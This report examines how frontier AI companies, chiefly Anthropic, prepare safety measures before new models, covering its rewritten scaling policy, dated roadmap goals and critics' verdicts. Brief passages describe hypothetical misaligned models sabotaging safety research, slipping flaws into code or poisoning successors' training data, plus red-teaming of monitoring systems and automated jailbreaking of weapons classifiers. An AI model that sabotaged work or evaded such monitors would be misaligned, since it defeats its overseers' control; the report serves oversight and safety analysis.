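# How AI companies prepare for their next generation of models, and how critics judge the preparation

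## What companies promise before the next generation of models

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A new generation is a model, or family of models, that is clearly more capable than the company's last, and it usually starts with a new and very expensive round of training. Greater capability brings more ways to do harm as well as good, since a model that writes working software can also write malware. Since 2023, the companies have therefore publicly promised to have certain protections ready before each new generation arrives. Some critics find these promises too vague to check. Others think the promises go beyond what the evidence supports, either because they doubt that the safeguards work or because they doubt that the danger is real.

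### From raw data to release

A model goes through several stages before its public release, and the stages overlap in practice. Staff first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, a very large set of learned numbers called the model weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

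Later training makes the base model useful. Developers train it to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the test results. Engineers then add other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters.

The company then deploys the model, often to its own staff and systems (internal deployment) before releasing it to customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

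Some preparation cannot wait for release, because a thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a filter on the public product does not stop someone who runs the stolen model on a private machine. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) points out that merely building a high-risk system can lead to harm if it leaks, if someone steals it, or if something goes wrong while the company is using it internally.

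Internal use is easier to overlook than theft. Companies use their newest models for about the most sensitive work they have, including work on code, training data and tests of other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. In April 2025, the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. The law has since begun to cover internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies to describe how they have used their models, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither specifies which details a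 company must disclose.

### What there is to prepare

The preparation falls into six areas, though companies draw the lines between them differently.

Misuse safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions on making a pathogen, are meant to stop people who want the model's help in doing harm. Controls on the model's own actions are for cases in which nobody asked for harm but the model, while working on a long task, does something its users would have forbidden. One example is software that monitors AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision). This software needs testing. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

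Security keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders away from the weights, for instance by limiting access to employees whose jobs require it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. One common method is to reward the model during reinforcement learning for answers that people prefer.

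Privacy covers personal information in a model's training data and in what its users type. A company can remove personal details from the training data before pretraining. Societal impact covers effects on people who may never use the model, such as workers whose jobs it changes. A company might pay to retrain those workers, or study whether its model treats some groups unfairly.

### Four forms of promise

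How a company words a promise determines what an outsider can later check. Promises often take one of four forms: a rule, a dated goal, a report or a delay. The sentences in this table are invented examples that show what would count as keeping or breaking each kind of promise.

| Form | Invented example | Kept if | Broken if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "If a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, an outside team will first have spent 30 days failing to defeat its filters before we release it." | The team finishes, the filters hold, and release follows. | The company releases the model with the test unfinished or failed. |
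| Dated goal | "By 1 June we aim to require two people's approval for any copying of model weights." | The requirement is in force on 1 June. | The date passes without it. Strictly this is a missed goal, not a broken commitment. |
| Report | "Within 30 days of each release we will publish the results of all our tests for dangerous capabilities." | Full results appear in time. | Results come late, or the company leaves some out. |
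| Delay | "We will not start pretraining our next model before 15 January." | No run starts until then. | A run starts on 10 January. |

Each form of promise has its own weakness. A rule requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold, so much depends on who decides that it has. If the company runs an easy test, or none, the rule never takes effect. A dated goal has the advantage of falling due whatever the model can do, but "we aim to" lets the company miss it without breaking its word, so it matters whether the company admits the miss and what it does next. A promise to report obliges a company only to disclose, so it could publish alarming results and release the model the same day without breaking the promise. A delay is hard for outsiders to verify because they cannot see a training run start, and the value of even a real delay depends on what the staff do with the time.

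Plenty of promises have none of these forms, as the early ones show.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Its eight items ranged from red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would) to watermarks on AI-generated images. Items about particular models applied only to the next generation, meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), which further companies signed, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore be committed to red-teaming a model that the July wording would have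 exempted.

Most of the companies' promises about testing and reporting applied to public releases, while the security promise covered unreleased model weights. Some promises were easy to check. The companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model in scope, and anyone can see whether a report exists. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* lists the system cards (documents on a model's tests and safeguards) that the company had published since signing, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and Sora. The companies also committed "generally" to "advancing" privacy, and it is hard to think of an event that would show a company had broken that promise.

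That October, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government tried to make these promises more precise. Its paper listed nine processes that a good company policy might contain, but required none of them. Six came from the July commitments. The most important addition, "responsible capability scaling", worked out the rule form in some detail. Companies would assess the risks before developing a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each threshold, and prepare to pause if those protections were not in place. The government also proposed a test of good wording, which was that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. It conceded that the science of testing was too young to catch every risk this way.

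By then, companies were writing such rules themselves, in documents now generally known as safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to release a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to continue developing one only if that score was "high" or below. Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs since, Anthropic most drastically in 2026.

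At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks within the thresholds they had set (quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*).

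In December 2025, ten months after the deadline for the first of these undertakings, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, including ten of the original sixteen. The six missing from its list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

Companies also followed through unevenly on the promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The other four belonged to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed in Seoul. Amazon, Naver and xAI did set conditions for halting release, which could be enough on a lenient reading of "develop or deploy". Cohere, by METR's reading, had set conditions for neither.

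Some of these promises are now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. The company has also argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

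### The argument for preparing before the final training run

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies do most of their risk management in the planning phase, before the final training run begins. The paper, most of whose authors are at the group SaferAI, draws on aviation and nuclear power. It gives two reasons for not waiting until the model has been trained and tested. Strong protection for the model's weights takes a long time to build, so a company that starts when the test results come in must either wait for it or go without. Commercial pressure to cut a safety measure short also grows as the release date approaches.

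The procedure starts with a risk tolerance, the amount of risk the company commits not to exceed. Staff then write out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm and estimate how likely each one is. From these estimates they derive pairs of thresholds, one for danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and one for protection, such as a level of security around the weights. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the protection threshold. In one invented example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the company must reach a set level of cyber security, which is supposed to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger, protection) determine the third. A company that cannot reach the required protection must pause development.

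Companies can do nearly all of this before the model exists, because researchers can use scaling laws to forecast which thresholds it is likely to cross. Scaling laws are regular relations between the resources used in training and the resulting ability. The measurement itself and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers have to wait for the training phase.

The point about lead times seems hard to dispute. The point about commercial pressure is weaker, since a company that sets its thresholds calmly can still rewrite them in a hurry. Campos and colleagues would partly address this by giving a board committee and independent auditors a say. Putting numbers on risk is a bigger problem. They admit that nobody can yet link capabilities to risks with much precision, and in early 2025 they found no AI developer with an explicit tolerance of the kind they recommend. In aviation, the American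 regulator sets one of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described the use of such established methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited.

Forecasts also miss things. Campos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who might assume that a model's dangerous biological knowledge comes from its training. That assumption fails once models can read very long documents, because a user can then supply the knowledge. OpenAI met a similar gap in 2026. It paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*.

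## Anthropic's change from a promise to stop to published plans

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release a dangerous model until it had safeguards to match. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The policy now consists mainly of published goals and regular risk reports, with a few firm commitments that are narrower than the original promise.

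### How the original policy worked

Anthropic's first policy required it to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such capable models would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

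Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped staff would work faster on a safeguard if the rules barred the company from launching a model without it, and that other companies might copy the policy. It also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade competitors and governments to act. It expected to need their help eventually because it doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone.

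The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

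Precise rules also made small failures visible. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

### ASL-3, the level that took effect

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It was mainly concerned that people with modest resources and expertise might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

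ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security. Anthropic's October 2024 plans divided the deployment safeguards into four layers. The company would vet customers, such as safety testers, who needed looser filters. For everyone else, classifiers (AI models trained to spot dangerous content) would check each request, and each answer as the model wrote it, and block what they caught. In slower monitoring afterward, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) and retrain the classifiers against them. The security plans included temporary access to model weights, approval by more than one person, and fake weights as bait for thieves.

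Anthropic changed the security standard just before it applied. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated insiders or any insiders working under pressure from a state. The earlier version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but a requirement is less binding than it looks if the company can change it in the month it takes effect.

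### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the rewrite of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It sets out both for each of four dangers.

| Ability of the AI system | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to all frontier developers |
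|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping make novel weapons of these kinds | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
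| Sabotaging work in sensitive places, such as an AI company | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on its monitoring | A strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Do ambitious security research, log and monitor AI development, test alignment, improve red-teaming and report the results | A strong argument covering attacks by states, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near level 4 |

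RAND, an American research organisation, has graded the security of model weights, and its level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need because it had found such lists too rigid, and it asked for "strong arguments" instead.

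Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document that partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give the company's view of the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. They cover some models that only its staff can use. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

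Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see a nearly complete text and publish their comments, including their opinion of the cuts. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days.

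Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or until its lead is gone. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which a close competitor is less careful. A sentence added in April 2026 commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider pausing" in situations that the two promises do not cover.

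### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic found it harder than expected to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Research ability was also hard to judge. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming difficult to rule out.

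This seems an honest account of the state of testing, but it does not obviously justify dropping the promise. Anthropic says that when it was unsure, it applied the safeguards anyway, and that it put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. The uncertainty was more of a problem for persuading others, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous will have trouble convincing a government. Anthropic also found the US government more interested in competitiveness and growth.

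Anthropic also argues that no company can reach the highest level of security alone. It quotes a RAND report that describes SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations, as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, from its commitments to its recommendations. SL4 may be too expensive for a company that wants to keep up with its competitors, but the RAND quotation is about SL5 and does not show that.

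The central argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. But Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", and the old footnote already made an exception for it. Every other developer can also make the same argument, and none of them will stop if they all accept it.

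Williams and Freund say that keeping the promise and using the exception when necessary would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own models added little danger, whether or not that was true. The old rules similarly gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees an advantage in Risk Reports that cannot block a release, because their authors have less reason to play down bad news. Mowshowitz, who relays this defence, grants that it has some force.

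### The case against the change

TIME magazine described the rewrite as "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge", and Mowshowitz agrees. He mainly objects that nothing in the new policy would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model. Under the old rules, a missing safeguard would have forced the company either to hold a model back or to admit that it had broken its promise. Now it must make a strong argument for safety only in limited circumstances, and it decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

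Mowshowitz is right on the main point: the policy names no level of danger at which Anthropic must withhold a model regardless of what its competitors do. But his criticism is a little too sweeping, because the promise to keep ASL-3 protections applies to new models, and a designated officer must approve decisions to deploy them. Still, an officer's approval is not a published condition that outsiders can check, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it has retained.

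Mowshowitz also worries that a company no longer required to be able to pause may stop preparing to do so, and may then find a pause impractical when it wants one. He thinks the measures planned for automated research miss the central danger. They guard against theft, malicious insiders and bad behaviour that tests can already find, but the greatest risk may come from models that improve so fast that earlier tests no longer apply.

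Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably. They still regret the loss of a strong signal, since a company that stopped work even though this badly hurt its business would have shown that it took the danger seriously. They fear that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic's example. They also suggest easy commitments that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They changed their minds partly because they valued the new reports and partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They would rather the company be open about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. This argument defends the rewrite well, but it also gives readers a reason to doubt the new promises.

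### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added the sentence about considering a pause, which the company described as a clarification. Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, the threshold for novel weapons is now based on whether a model can replace scarce expert skill, and the scale of harm is lowered from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose every cut it makes to a public Risk Report. It also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

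The threshold for automated research caused the most trouble. Under the February version, a model would have crossed it by being able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. If AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic concedes that the idea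 has "proven difficult to operationalize", so the threshold remains ambiguous, even though that ambiguity was part of the reason for rewriting the policy.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

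On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Relying on forecasts has an advantage, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But the company did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. It made the announcement in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page.

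Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The measures it had promised to take on its own, such as monitoring its AI development, now matter more, while SL4 security remains a recommendation. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and meeting it would have required the company to show how it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps the company had voluntarily taken towards them.

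### What outsiders can still hold Anthropic to

Readers can easily check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on schedule. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second in August, so the third is due by February 2027. Readers can also check whether Anthropic discloses its cuts to the reports, reports missed Roadmap goals and publishes changes to the policy on time.

Anthropic's firmest promise about safeguards is to keep ASL-3 protections, but outsiders can verify little of it. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The policy requires Risk Reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described earlier. Because of this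 requirement, the public learned of a problem it would otherwise have had little chance of discovering, though long after the problem began.

Outside review can correct the company's reasoning as well. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response, and issued an updated review to cover the changes. Anthropic had described its early outside reviews as pilots that the policy did not yet require. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report.

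The next report will show whether outside review has become compulsory. Anthropic has declared the automated-research threshold met, but it based the declaration on future models, and the rule on outside review applies when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The company could therefore argue that none of its present models triggers the rule. It could also change the rule, since the board may amend any part of the policy after consulting the Trust, provided that Anthropic publishes the new text and a record of the changes by the day the new text takes effect.

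## Anthropic's dated safety goals for 2026 and what became of them

Most of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap have dates, which makes it the easiest of the company's new documents to check. Anthropic set the first eight in February 2026, with deadlines from April 2026 to July 2027, and has added four since. By early December it had counted six of the twelve as complete and retired one, and it had not described any as missed.

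### Why Anthropic publishes deadlines

Anthropic hopes that a public deadline will make its departments cooperate. Many of the goals depend on people who have different managers and other priorities. To block requests about weapons, for example, researchers have to train a classifier, engineers have to fit it into every product, and someone has to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks. Anthropic calls the deadline a "forcing function" and thinks its old policy served as one for the ASL-3 safeguards. In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company also hopes that other developers will borrow from the goals and publish their own.

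The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change them at any time, and says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot meet it. Outsiders can see that a goal has changed, but they have only Anthropic's explanation of why, which is what this rule depends on. The policy does require Risk Reports to cover changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals.

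When the new policy appeared, Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that the Roadmap was fully subject to change. He also asked whether Anthropic had chosen softer wording to avoid violating laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. He offered no evidence, but a law that holds companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to prefer goals to commitments.

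Anthropic had said how confident it was of meeting most of the goals it has since closed. It was "highly confident" that it would write an internal report on data retention and choose its first security research projects. It had only moderate confidence in its red-teaming goal because progress on research problems like this one is hard to predict. These statements help readers tell whether a missed goal was a surprise or a known risk.

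The public version of the Roadmap omits some material to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about current defences. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose each cut from its Risk Reports but not from the Roadmap, so readers may not know which goals have missing details.

### The twelve goals

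The wording and dates in this table come from the Roadmap and from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of closed goals and their earlier versions.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete; Anthropic announced two projects on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve safeguards, then set a further goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March; no further goal |
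| Publish "ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks globally | 1 July 2026 | None | Complete; on 8 July Anthropic said its Advanced AI Framework of June had met the goal |
| Keep Claude's Constitution up to date, check training data against it, and assess Claude's alignment | 1 October 2026 | Rule on updating the public text reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October |
| Build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
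| Investigate attacks "with minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Move toward "eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, which AI then analyses | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board": achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Data centre and platform security added on 19 October | Open |
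| Mock secure research environment, phase 1: list the components needed and estimate costs and timelines (added 2 April) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype of provable inference (added 2 April) | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" in October | "Broadly achieved", and "in full" |
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators (added 19 October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
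| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not (added 19 October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

Four of the six completed goals required little more than a document or a first step. Anthropic had to choose some projects, write a report for its leaders, publish policy proposals and list the parts of a secure research environment. Most of the harder work is in the goals that are still open.

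The policy proposals are an example of a completed goal from which readers can learn little. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anyone can confirm that the document exists and is dated June, before the deadline, but whether it is "ambitious" is a matter of opinion. Three months after counting the goal as met, the company wrote that its framework focused on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, and that governments might also need to control the speed of development. It then set a new goal on that subject.

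### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and has had hundreds of participants. In February the company set a goal of building an internal method for getting past the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method was to match or exceed "the current collective abilities" of all the bounty's participants. A report would then assess whether the company's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

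Anthropic finished almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The bounties posed eight questions, and Anthropic tried the system on the same eight against three generations of classifiers, comparing each result with the best human submission. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

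This is a strong result, because beating the best submission on a question means beating everyone who tried it, which is much harder than beating a typical participant. But it isn't quite the comparison Anthropic had promised, because a crowd is valuable partly for the variety of what it finds. Suppose that participants got past a classifier through ten different weaknesses, and the automated system found an eleventh that worked better than any of them. The system would win the comparison, but fixing the weakness it found could leave the other ten unfixed. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate, but the figures it gave compare only the best results.

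The goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used only biological classifiers, and Anthropic reported no chemical results. The same system may work on both, since in each case it has to get dangerous text past a model trained to detect it.

It is less clear whether recent bounties can represent "all" participants. Using them makes sense because a trick that worked on an old classifier may be useless against a new one. But Anthropic did not say how many people took part in these rounds, and a small turnout would have made the best human submission easier to beat. The 24 comparisons are also less independent than they look, because the system faced the same eight questions three times. A method that happened to suit those questions would have done well throughout.

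On the public evidence, Anthropic met the goal for biological weapons but has not shown that it did so for chemical weapons. The company planned to publish a fuller account, which could show whether it met the chemical weapons goal if it includes the chemical results, the number of participants and how the company scored submissions.

Anthropic originally set this goal because it expected that it might one day face state-sponsored teams more sophisticated than anything its bounties could simulate. Defeating the bounty participants does not show how such a team would do. A jailbreak test also cannot detect that a classifier is switched off, as it was in Anthropic's exchanges with contractors. After discovering that gap, the company wrote that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to Constantin.

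### The security research projects

The February Roadmap listed seven candidates for ambitious security research, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a way for researchers to work with models without accessing the weights. Anthropic picked a mock secure research environment from the list and also provable inference, which was not on it.

The first project was meant to show how Anthropic would work under extreme security, and how much slower that work would be. Staff would simulate, at very small scale, isolated networks with a few limited connections to the outside and matching physical protections. Only the first phase had a deadline. By 15 May, staff were to list the components such an environment would need and make a preliminary estimate of its costs and timelines.

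Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it had moved the staff responsible to its broad programme of security improvements, where it thought they would do more good. That may well have been the right choice, since thieves often get in through ordinary weaknesses. The decision also shows the limits of a public deadline, because the security programme was not due until July 2027. Anthropic's Roadmap, published in May, then mistakenly gave the new date as 15 September, and the error went uncorrected for twelve weeks.

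In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project. Staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. They had listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production, but had largely left out the physical protections "in favor of other work".

Anthropic did more than the dated part of the goal required, which was a list and an estimate. But the description of the whole project also included physical protections, and an isolated network gives much less protection if an intruder can walk up to the machines. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it had left these out. On the same day, it added physical security at its data centres to its broader security goal, which may fill part of the gap by July 2027.

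The project also seems to have changed the company's mind. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. In October, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running a finished model this way is easier than doing all research in isolation, but the plan is still a practical result of a project that the company had said it might drop after the first phase.

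Provable inference is meant to detect tampering. Someone who broke into Anthropic's systems might alter a model after training or replace its answers on the way to the user, and the output could still look normal. The goal was a prototype that could reliably trace an answer to a particular set of weights. Anthropic reported that it had built one that ran on its production systems. It said that during development, staff had also begun digitally signing all of the company's internal model output and had found one rare, harmless fault through the signatures.

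At the same time, Anthropic renamed "provable inference" "inference verification", explaining that it could protect the output in several ways and that "provable" suggested too narrow an approach. The change matters because a signature and a proof offer different assurances. A signature shows that nobody has altered a text since the holder of a secret key signed it, but doesn't by itself show which model wrote the text.

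Two weeks later the company published something closer to the original name. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses a zkSNARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that can confirm a calculation without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given answer. A customer could use the proof to check that a reseller had not secretly substituted a cheaper model. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which would make it impractical to prove every answer from a busy service. The goal was only to produce a prototype, though, and the code is now open for others to examine.

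### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic trains its Claude models using Claude's Constitution, a public document describing the character and principles it wants them to have. The goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" was due on 1 October 2026 and had two main parts.

In the first part, Anthropic would keep the public text consistent with the one it used internally and check a representative sample of its later training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the text. In the second, it would test each major new model's alignment and use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to learn things it could not learn from behaviour alone. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that its models were safe, probably by checking whether its tests could detect models that staff had deliberately trained to misbehave.

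Anthropic changed the goal once before the deadline. The February wording gave it 90 days to update the public text after a relevant internal update. In July it specified that the 90 days began when it deployed a model trained on the new text. The company called this a clarification, but it could delay publication by months, since that much time may pass between rewriting the document and deploying a model trained on it.

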